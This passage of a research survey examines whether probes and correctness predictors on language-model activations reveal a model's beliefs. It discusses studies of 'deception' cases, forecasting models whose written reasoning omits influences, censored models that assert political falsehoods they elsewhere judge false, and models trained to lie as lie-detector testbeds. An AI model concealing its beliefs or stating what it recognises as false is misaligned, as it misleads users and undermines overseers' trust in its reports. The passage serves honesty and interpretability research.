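Economists use that second calculation to find out what people believe. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes asking a person for a probability $x$, then paying them $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. Someone who wants to maximize their expected payment will report their actual credence. The method fails with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Training a predictor uses the same formula, but with the answer key in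 place of the speaker's expectations, so the rule that would lead a person to say 0.9 leads the predictor to output 0.6.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the point with a forecaster whose only source on stock prices is an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does well by reversing the uncle's predictions, so the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's views but always contradict them. A predictor that lowers an overconfident model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 does a milder version of this.

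The 0.6 is more useful to a user deciding whether to check an answer, but it differs from the model's own belief by 0.3. Developers would be wrong to label it "the model is 60% sure", although "60% likely to be correct" would be well calibrated.

The predictor's output matches the model's credence only when that credence already equals $P(Y=1 \mid h)$, and ordinary calibration does not guarantee this. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 on two equal-sized groups of questions, and gets 90% of one group right and 50% of the other. It is calibrated, because 70% of its answers are right overall. But if the activations differ between the groups, the predictor will output 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. For the two to match, the model must be calibrated and its activations must contain no further information about whether it will be right.

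Even if the predictor's number perfectly matched the model's confidence, the match could be a coincidence, as when two people independently arrive at the same estimate. An engineer could test this by changing the model's confidence without changing its accuracy and checking whether the number changes too. The experiments by Kadavath and colleagues came close to this test when misleading hints raised P(IK). Such hints presumably make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so P(IK) may have been following the model's confidence. But the predictor had never trained on hints. Training it on such cases would teach it to discount misleading hints, so it would predict correctness better but be a worse guide to what the model had come to believe.

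### Whether another model can predict it just as well

Kadavath and colleagues worried that P(IK) might capture only how hard a question is in general. To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. They fitted a P(IK) predictor to each and looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one of the models got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right.

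Each predictor therefore favoured the questions its own model could answer, but by only about 6 points. The gap would be zero if the predictors measured only general difficulty, and much larger if they perfectly predicted what each model knows. Even then, it would probably be well below 100 points, because similar models tend to disagree on questions that each gets right only some of the time.

A system has privileged access if it can learn about its own states in a way that an outside observer with the same public information cannot. If a correctness score drew on something private to the model, a predictor built from that model should predict its correctness better than one built from another model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models, training each on its own record of right and wrong answers and on the other's record. Xiao and colleagues later did the same with two larger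 models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Whose correctness | Predicted by the same model | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (Kadavath and colleagues) | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Model B (Kadavath and colleagues) | 0.872 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, question only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
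| Llama3-70B, question only | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, answer shown | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B, answer shown | 0.788 | 0.875 |

Averaging the advantage over both models in a pair cancels any general difference in their strength as predictors. The average advantage of self-prediction is about 0.01 both in the 2022 experiment and for Qwen and Llama when they see only the question. When Qwen and Llama also see the answer, self-prediction is worse by nearly 0.02. Effects this small could easily be noise, so these results give little support to privileged access.

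Xiao and colleagues mostly report how often each predictor correctly judged whether an answer was right. When the answers were shown, Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers correctly 84.4% of the time, against 80.7% for Llama3-70B itself. They attribute this gap to Qwen2.5-72B being better at answering the questions, since it got 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama3-70B got 78.3%. When they removed the answers to take away this advantage, the gap shrank to 78.2% against 77.6%. But a predictor that always guessed that Llama3-70B would be right would also score about 78%, so these two figures are weak evidence of how well either model predicts. AUROC is more informative here, and by that measure too the two models are about equally good at predicting whether Llama3-70B will be right.

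Fine-tuning a model to predict correctness might destroy the private information it started with, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning them, asking each to judge the answers of all five. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model, including itself, but its AUROC was lower for its own answers (0.794) than for those of any other model. Gemma3-4B scored 0.587 on its own answers, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.822 on the same answers. A likely reason is that a model judging its own answer often still has the false belief that produced it.

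Outside predictors also learn from a model's track record. When Xiao and colleagues removed the models' names from a version of their eight-model predictor that received only the question and the chosen option, its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%. The full predictor also worked on Phi-3-mini, whose record it had not been trained on. Its AUROC was 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record and 0.643 for Phi-3-mini's P(True). Such a predictor can be very useful, but its only access to what Phi-3-mini believes is through the wording of Phi-3-mini's answers.

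These experiments show that a predictor can score well on correctness without using the model's beliefs, as the mathematics would suggest. They don't show that models have no beliefs of their own to report. Whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model, so a better-informed outsider has an advantage in predicting it. A geography teacher may predict which capitals a pupil will get right better than the pupil can, but the pupil still has beliefs about capitals.

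Experiments on predicting a model's behaviour instead of its correctness are less exposed to this problem, but their results conflict. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reviews the dispute. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues tested models' judgments about language and found that similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-prediction. They also argue that introspection requires privileged access, not just a causal link between a state and the report of it.

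For honesty, whether a state causes the report of it seems to matter more than whether the speaker can detect that state better than others can. If a woman can tell that her husband is tired before he notices it himself, he is still sincere when he says so, because his remark expresses how he feels. The corresponding test for a model is whether the same internal state produces both the predictor's number and the model's other behaviour.

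### A signal that affects the model's verdict

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, trained a probe on the model's own judgments instead of an answer key. They gave Gemma 3 27B a set of 7,227 trivia questions and had it state its confidence in each answer by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a separate prompt, they showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, "Y" or "N".

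The probe took the activations at the line break just after the answer and learned to predict whether the model would later reply "Y" or "N". This type of language model processes text from left to right, so those activations can't contain anything about the instruction to verify, which comes later. The table shows how the probe's score correlated with other quantities. The strength of the verdict is the log-probability of "Y" minus that of "N".

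| Correlation of the probe score with | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the model's later verdict | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Whether the answer was correct | 0.46 | – |
| Log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The scores in the first row are high partly because the researchers trained the probe to predict the verdict, although they scored each question with a probe that had not trained on it. The probe could predict the verdict before the model had received the instruction, and this is more informative than how high the scores are. Levinstein and Herrmann suspected that a model asked about its beliefs produces a reasonable reply without decoding any internal state. This result is evidence against that suspicion for verdicts on trivia answers.

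The wrong answers are the best test of whether the score reflects the model's own belief or only the answer's correctness. They are all incorrect, so a score that tracked only correctness could not distinguish between them. The probe separated the errors the model later rejected from those it confirmed, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best combination of the answer's probability and the model's stated confidence reached 0.715.

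Gemma's verdicts are also a real case of the overconfidence in the worked example. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of all its answers were right, only about 82% of those it confirmed were right. Yet in the 1,000 trials the researchers used for their causal tests, the log-probability of "Y" exceeded that of "N" by 14.2 on average, or odds of more than a million to one. These odds may not express a credence, but if they do, it is far too high. A predictor trained on correctness, with only the verdict as input, would learn to output about 0.82 for "Y".

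To test whether the model relies on the signal, Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer by replacing its token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input, with averages from other trials. They measured how well the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones using $d'$, a standard index on which 0 means no ability. Scrambling lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations only at the line break in layer 30 of 62, and $d'$ rose to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss.

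Probes could read the same information at two later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect. This is an example of the gap Millière and Buckner describe between information being present in a model and the model relying on it.

The model also keeps the signal outside the line break. Replacing the activations at the line break with averages did no harm, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Replacing the activations at both tokens lowered $d'$ more than replacing those at the answer token alone (to 0.31 rather than 0.82 at layer 27, for example).

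The researchers also fitted a P(IK) probe at the same layer, using the fraction of 20 sampled answers that were right. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to that of the verdict probe (cosine similarity 0.007), which they take to show that the two signals are geometrically independent. This is weaker evidence than it looks. For probe directions $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$, the covariance of the two scores is

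$$\text{cov}(\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}h,\ \mathbf{w}_2^{\top}h) = \mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_2$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Perpendicular directions can therefore give correlated scores whenever the activations are correlated with one another. A regression gives better support. With P(IK), stated confidence, the verdict and the answer's probability already included, adding the verdict probe's score raised the AUROC for predicting whether the model would change its answer from 0.919 to 0.958. The score therefore contains something that P(IK) and the model's visible behaviour do not.

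The signal may reflect how the model assesses any proposed answer, rather than a special view of its own state. When the researchers showed Gemma wrong answers written by another model and labelled them "the candidate's answer", it accepted 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. A probe trained on Gemma's own answers still predicted Gemma's verdicts on obviously wrong answers fairly well (AUROC 0.84). We can call the signal a belief even so, because a belief that the hall of fame is in Wyoming is about Wyoming and doesn't require the model to represent itself.

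### Whether a report and the behaviour share a cause

A model can describe itself accurately for the wrong reason. For example, it might have learned from its training text what models like it usually do, and happen to be right. Atkinson and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness from grounding. A self-report is faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if the process it describes produces the report.

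They trained models to choose on behalf of invented characters. Each character had random preferences over five features of some product. A character called Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care about the noise and price of washing machines. The value of an option $x$ was a weighted sum,

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \cdot \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

where $p_i$ is the weight on feature $i$ and $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the ends of its range. The models saw only pairs of options and the right choice, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked for the weights and compared the reply with those they had inferred from the model's choices. The weights were random, so common sense could not supply the answer.

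Qwen3-32B learned to choose well before it could accurately report the weights behind its choices. After 1,000 training steps, those weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ones, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only about 0.25 with those behind its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions ended up reporting weights that tended to be the opposite of those behind their choices. These reports would be informative to anyone who knew to reverse them, but they would still be wrong.

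To look for a shared cause, the researchers took the checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained small add-on modules on top of each, one character at a time. This gave 32 matched pairs of models that all chose well, but only one model in each pair reported faithfully. The researchers estimated how much each part of a module contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

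To check this, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the module's effect on the other task came back. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same fraction of the effect. This is good evidence that the faithful models used much of the same machinery to choose and to describe their choices.

In the main comparison, every faithful model came from the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one from the earlier, so some of the difference could be due to the extra training rather than to faithfulness. The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, so the method can separate the groups but can't certify an individual report. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives accurate reports through an unrelated mechanism.

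A correctness head is always grounded in one sense, because the activations cause the number. Those activations may or may not also affect what the model does, such as whether it declines to answer or looks something up. In the trained case, where the model itself writes "only an 18% chance", the open question is whether the state that produces the figure also makes the model less likely to rely on "Wyoming" in later steps.

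### When an internal state counts as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two existing methods for reading a model's beliefs. One, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, trains a probe on statements labelled true or false. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for LLaMA 30B, it classified between 81% and 83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences scored between 37% and 41% on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60% when the training set also included the affirmative versions of the test statements and some labelled negations about companies.

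The other method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no answer key. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to 1. To stop the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, its training also penalises the square of the smaller probability. The outputs therefore can't be read as credences, because training pushes them towards the extremes even if the model is unsure. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur almost none. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes met the training objective but classified only 50% to 57% of statements correctly. Most had learned to detect which sentence contained a negation.

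They argue that better data won't fully solve either problem. Researchers can label only settled, unambiguous claims, and on those claims many properties coincide with truth. A probe could be detecting "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online", and nobody would notice until it met a claim that was true but unpopular. Logical consistency doesn't rule out such properties either. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ of it,

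$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the requirement just as well as a probe for truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann also adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for when a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the system must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing. The last condition is a particular problem for correctness predictors. If a model firmly believes something false, its belief misrepresents the world, and a readout of that belief should be high. But a correctness predictor learns to output a low number in such cases, because it is trained to predict errors, and a systematic false belief produces predictable ones.

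Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements for a belief-like state, each a matter of degree. The state should be accurate on questions where the model would be expected to have true beliefs, coherent across negations and paraphrases, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to decide what to output. They look inside the model because its behaviour gives limited evidence and it may have no preferences from which to infer beliefs. Their reason for requiring accuracy and coherence is similar to one Wilder gives in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs*. Almost any behaviour makes sense if one attributes strange enough beliefs, so the attribution is useful only when measured against some standard of what a rational agent would believe.

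Correctness predictors do well on accuracy within their training subjects, but their outputs may not be coherent as probabilities. P(IK) is not a probability for any claim about rodeos, so it can't be compared with the probability of a claim's negation. A head that reads both the question and the answer does give each answer a number, but the numbers for different answers can conflict. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time when it answers "Idaho" to questions of this sort, and 30% of the time when it answers "Wyoming". A perfectly calibrated head could then output 0.9 for Idaho and 0.3 for Wyoming on the same question. Each number would accurately summarize a different set of past answers, but they add up to 1.2 even though at most one answer can be right, so they could not both be the credences of one coherent agent.

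A predictor trained on one task also may not work as well on another. When Xiao and colleagues trained their general predictor on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, as good as a predictor trained on TriviaQA. But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023, until they rescaled it with 5% of the new data. Kumaran and colleagues' verdict probe, when trained on trivia, reached an AUROC of only 0.587 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, though a probe trained on that task reached 0.934 on trivia.

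More recent work on truth probes is encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four requirements to probes on the activations of several models. The probes were highly accurate in large models, and shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate, and uniformity depended on training the probes on varied data. They conclude that models can have beliefs under some accounts that define belief by its role. The shifting experiments show that a model responds to changes along the direction, but not that it relies on that direction when nobody interferes.

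### Which predictors could report a belief

The most useful questions for distinguishing a predictor that reports the model's belief from one that forecasts correctness are those the model gets confidently wrong. On these questions, a predictor that reports belief should give a high score, while a good forecast of correctness should be low.

| Type of predictor | Expected output when the model is confidently wrong | Could it report the model's belief? |
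|---|---|---|
| Separate model trained on graded answers | Low | No, it estimates reliability from outside |
| Head or probe trained on correctness | Low | Not by design, though the numbers can coincide |
| P(True) from the unchanged model | High | Possibly, if it survives rewording and fits the model's other behaviour |
| Probe trained on true and false statements | Unclear | Possibly, if it meets the four requirements |
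| Probe trained on the model's own verdicts or choices | High | Yes, if interventions show that the model uses the state |

A probe trained on the model's own verdicts is the strongest candidate for reporting the model's belief, because its training doesn't reward correcting the model's mistakes. It still needs causal tests, and a verdict can differ from what the model believes. If a model had been trained to confirm its own answers whatever it believed, the probe would predict those confirmations, not the belief. Researchers could reduce this risk by checking the probe's score against several kinds of behaviour, including the model's choices when wrong answers are penalised.

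The 0.18 for the rodeo question came from a head trained to predict whether answers are correct. The model may also have had low credence in any answer it gave, but the 0.18 is not good evidence of that.

The derivation also applies to probabilities that a model states in words. If developers reward the model by scoring these against an answer key, it again earns the most by stating how often it is right. A model with a credence of 0.9 could learn to write "60%" while still acting as though it were nearly certain, for example by never checking such answers when it could. But this kind of training can also change the rest of the model, which fitting a probe to a frozen model cannot do. If the model also began to check those answers and to decline bets worth taking only if its chance of being right is above 60%, there would be good reason to say that its credence had become 0.6 and that it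 was stating it sincerely.

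## Controlled experiments: cases in which the readout and the words disagree

When a predictor outputs 0.18 and the model answers "Wyoming" without hedging, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows it is guessing and is hiding this. Researchers have found many disagreements of this kind between a readout and a model's words, but there are at least four possible explanations:

1. Concealed belief: the model believes one thing and says another. It might represent Idaho as the right answer, for example, and write "Wyoming" anyway.
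2. Lost information: the model has relevant information that never reaches its reply. It might reject "Wyoming" if someone asked it to check the answer, but show no doubt when it first answers.
3. Unused information: the probe works out something from the activations that plays no part in what the model does. The activations might show that the question is about a small museum, and the probe might have learned from an answer key that the model usually gets such questions wrong.
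4. Probe error: the readout is wrong, as when Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained predictor gave low scores to passages that the model could complete.

The disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and more than one can apply. The table lists the further evidence researchers would need for each explanation and what that explanation would mean for the model's honesty.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What it would mean for honesty |
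|---|---|---|
| Concealed belief | The model acts on a different answer in other settings, and something in its training or prompt favours the false reply | The reply is insincere |
| Lost information | The model reveals the information when someone asks in another way | The model fails to express something, but may not misstate any belief |
| Unused information | Changing the activations that the probe reads makes no difference to the model's behaviour | Nothing |
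| Probe error | The readout fails on new subjects or against an independent check | Nothing |

### Early results with small models

By 2023, several research groups had noticed that a probe on a model's activations was often slightly more accurate about factual statements than the model's own answers, and some compared this to deception. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined the disagreements one by one in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are far weaker than today's models, and three sets of two-choice questions. The model's answer was whichever option it gave the higher probability. The probe was a linear classifier on the final layer, trained on labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones.

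They divided the disagreements into three classes. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. The model might give "yes" a probability of 0.95 while the probe gives "no" a probability of 0.55. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In "heterogeneity", the model and the probe each do better on different questions.

The table gives the percentage of right answers. For the last column, Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two probabilities, $\lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}$, and chose the weight $\lambda$ using 500 separate examples. A dash means that averaging did not improve on the probe.

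| Questions | Model tested | Model's answers | Probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exams) | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (factual claims) | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Most disagreements occurred where either the model or the probe was uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The SciQ averages are hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe reads the model's true belief and the output distorts it, because averaging in distorted answers should not make the probe's more accurate. The probe had learned from many labelled examples, while the model had seen none. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-and-answer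 pairs, its own answers beat the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe led by 1.7 on BoolQ.

Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. The models' own answers on CREAK were barely better than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results substantially. The prompt may therefore have failed to bring out what the models had encoded, which explains the CREAK results better than concealed belief does. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have found lies. They kept the word "deception" to match earlier research, and note that this pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

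### Overconfident forecasts

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) compares a probe with the confidence that a model states in words. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was fine-tuned to predict news events. It reads some articles, reasons in writing, and then gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether each forecast would turn out correct. They repeated the comparison with two general-purpose models, without fine-tuning them.

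| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The Eternis model's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44% of the time. The probe halved the calibration error, but by AUROC it was no better than the stated probabilities at telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones. Anyone with the model's track record could make a similar correction without reading activations, by replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. The probe's better calibration therefore doesn't show that the model's internal confidence was lower than its stated confidence.

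The two GLM models differ in that the probe also ranked their forecasts better than their stated confidence did. This lead may have come from the probe picking up an answer or a probability that the models sometimes mentioned partway through their reasoning. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe still led by 0.110 in AUROC for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, the lead shrank from 0.099 to 0.055, and the interval included zero. The activations of at least one model therefore contained information about likely errors that its stated confidence left out. The comparison can't show whether the model used that information for anything else, so we can't tell whether the information was lost or never used.

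The probe did not always outperform the model's stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to state its confidence accurately, then tested it on competition mathematics. The probe was best at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. But the model's stated confidence, after rescaling, had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

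Another of their experiments is evidence against concealed belief. They made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately, without reasoning, and looked at every answer to which it gave a noticeable probability. When the model answered wrongly, the right answer was usually not among these candidates. If it had been hiding a better forecast, that forecast would presumably have been one of them.

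Sarfati and colleagues also call their probe a lie detector, based on a test in which they removed one news article at a time from the prompt. The 8B model's stated forecast moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 removals. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), its written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these 107 cases.

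In these cases the readout and the stated forecast agreed, and only the written explanation left something out. People also often fail to mention what influenced them, usually because they don't know. The experiment averaged only three runs per prompt, so some of the smaller shifts may be chance. When the prompt instead included a fabricated article, the model accepted and openly cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and relied on it without mentioning it on only 12. A model that systematically concealed its evidence would not cite the article so often.

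### Errors that a probe detects and the model ignores

The title of *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, August 2026) suggests that models know about errors they do not mention. The researchers wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, then made versions with a wrong result planted in an earlier step, such as a number off by one or ten times too large. Small Qwen and Llama models had to carry on from there. The researchers then trained a linear probe to tell the contexts with a planted error from the clean ones.

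The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 for all five model variants, but the models' words gave almost no indication of whether an answer was correct. The four variants that answered without extended reasoning never hedged in 258 answers each. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers with the lowest scores were wrong about as often as answers with the highest. They conclude that stated confidence filters for whether the output looks plausible and does not reflect a graded assessment of the steps behind it.

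This seems at first to be a clear case of lost information, but three of their other results favour unused information:

- The same probe could not predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. Its AUROC for that task was between 0.47 and 0.53, or about chance. (The planted errors lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points, so there were probably few such failures to predict, and the estimate is less precise than the one for detection.)
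- When the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step, the share of cases that the probe flagged fell from between 96% and 100% to between 32% and 39%, but the final answers became no more accurate. Whatever the probe was detecting, it was not the main cause of the wrong answers.
- Part of the signal was visible in the text itself. A probe on the average of the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, already reached an AUROC of about 0.91.

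A probe trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, so it had learned something more general than a list of suspicious numbers. But Goel and colleagues claim only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. A model that continues from a wrong number without comment is insincere only if it believes the number is wrong. A successful probe doesn't establish that, because it could detect an error the model hasn't recognized.

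### Several self-assessments from one model

A model may not have a single inner opinion, though comparing one readout with its words can suggest that it does. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) collected three self-assessments on the same questions from four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training (12 versions in all). After each answer, Moon asked the model for the probability that the answer was correct. Moon measured P(True) and P(IK) in separate conversations. Here P(IK) is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether it knows the answer, so it needs no trained head.

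When the models had to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right. But in nine of the 12 versions, between 84% and 100% of the stated confidences were 0.9 or higher. The table shows the final version of each model. Its last column is based on an average, or "expected", confidence, which Moon calculated from the probabilities the model gave to every number from 0 to 100 just before it wrote one.

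| Model | Share of stated confidences at 0.9 or above | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, P(IK) | AUROC, expected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 93% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 99% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 84% | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 64% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Tulu 3 almost always stated a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a user could learn very little from the number. Yet its expected confidence, the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On average, the model must have given lower numbers more probability when its answer was wrong, but rarely enough to make one of them the most probable. Moon had the models write the most probable token each time, so this difference was lost from the text. This is the clearest case of lost information in this group of studies, but calling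 it concealment would be an exaggeration, since the loss happened when the software picked a number. A developer could recover much of the information by reporting the expected confidence instead.

For OLMo 2, the expected confidence was no better than chance, even though P(IK) reached 0.74, so asking about confidence did not reveal the information that P(IK) captured. P(IK) ranked answers better than P(True) in four of the 12 versions and worse in the other eight. The researcher's choice of readout can therefore affect whether the readout disagrees with the model's words.

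The model's decisions might settle which signal reflects its credence, as with Ramsey's bets. Moon told the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a stated threshold, and gave credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

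Without the line, some versions behaved in ways that no fixed credence could explain, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. This happened on up to 40% of one version's questions. Moon also compared the models' decisions with P(True), P(IK) and stated confidence, and calls the comparison fragile because the results changed with the grading method and the treatment of answers that differed between prompts. These small models may not have a stable credence in many of their answers. Where they don't, their words have no belief to contradict, so a disagreement between two signals isn't evidence of insincerity.

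Signals can also agree and both be wrong. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two small models to identify dishes in photographs, choosing from four options, and degraded the images in various ways. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 under all 19 conditions. The average probability of the tokens in its answer was usually more informative. With heavy motion blur, for example, token probability had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.57 for stated confidence. (Each condition had about 100 images, and some of the highest scores rest on a single wrong answer.)

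In very dark images, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and token probability by 0.06, and neither signal then distinguished errors from correct answers well. A developer comparing the two would have found nothing unusual. An answer can therefore be wrong even when the model's words and a readout agree, and a disagreement between them doesn't show that the answer is insincere.

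### Censored topics

A disagreement is better evidence of a concealed belief when the model has a reason to say something false. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* examines two such models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 90 questions they often answered falsely. Qwen3-32B usually gave false answers when asked how government policies had affected Uyghur traditions, such as that the government had always been committed to protecting them, but it occasionally answered truthfully. These models are more realistic test cases than most because nobody designed them to be test cases for lying.

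The researchers showed each model its own replies and asked whether they were factually accurate. When they presented a reply as the work of another model, the censored models classified it almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship. Asking a model whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased was less reliable. Qwen3-32B flagged too many truthful replies, and the 8-billion-parameter model flagged truthful replies more often than false ones.

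They also trained probes on pairs of identical statements that had nothing to do with Chinese politics. One statement in each pair followed an instruction to give accurate information, and the other followed an instruction to give false information. These probes still distinguished false replies on censored topics from true ones. The probes did nearly as well as self-classification for the smaller model and somewhat worse for Qwen3-32B. The researchers left out replies for which their measures of truthfulness conflicted, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

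These results rule out simple ignorance, and probe error is unlikely because the probes agree with the models' own judgments. That leaves concealed belief and lost information. Concealed belief fits well, because each model asserts something in one setting that it recognises as false in another, and its training explains why. But a model could instead lack a single view, and produce the official version when a user asks and the accurate version when it grades someone else's work. The case for concealed belief would be stronger if researchers showed that the state behind the model's accurate judgment was also active, and had some influence, while the model wrote the false reply.

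The censored models also show a weakness in how Ren and colleagues measure lying. Their procedure uses neutral questions to find out what the model believes, but on a censored topic those questions also trigger the false reply. The procedure would probably record the falsehood as the model's belief, or record no belief at all. Evans and colleagues' definition of an AI lie seems to fit better because it doesn't depend on belief, although the false statements here mainly benefit the developer, not the speaker.

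### Models trained to lie

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building models with a known secret. But to test a lie detector, they need to be sure the model is lying. A model trained to claim the sky is green lies only if it still believes the sky is some other colour. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or produce the sentence as a reflex, with no belief either way.

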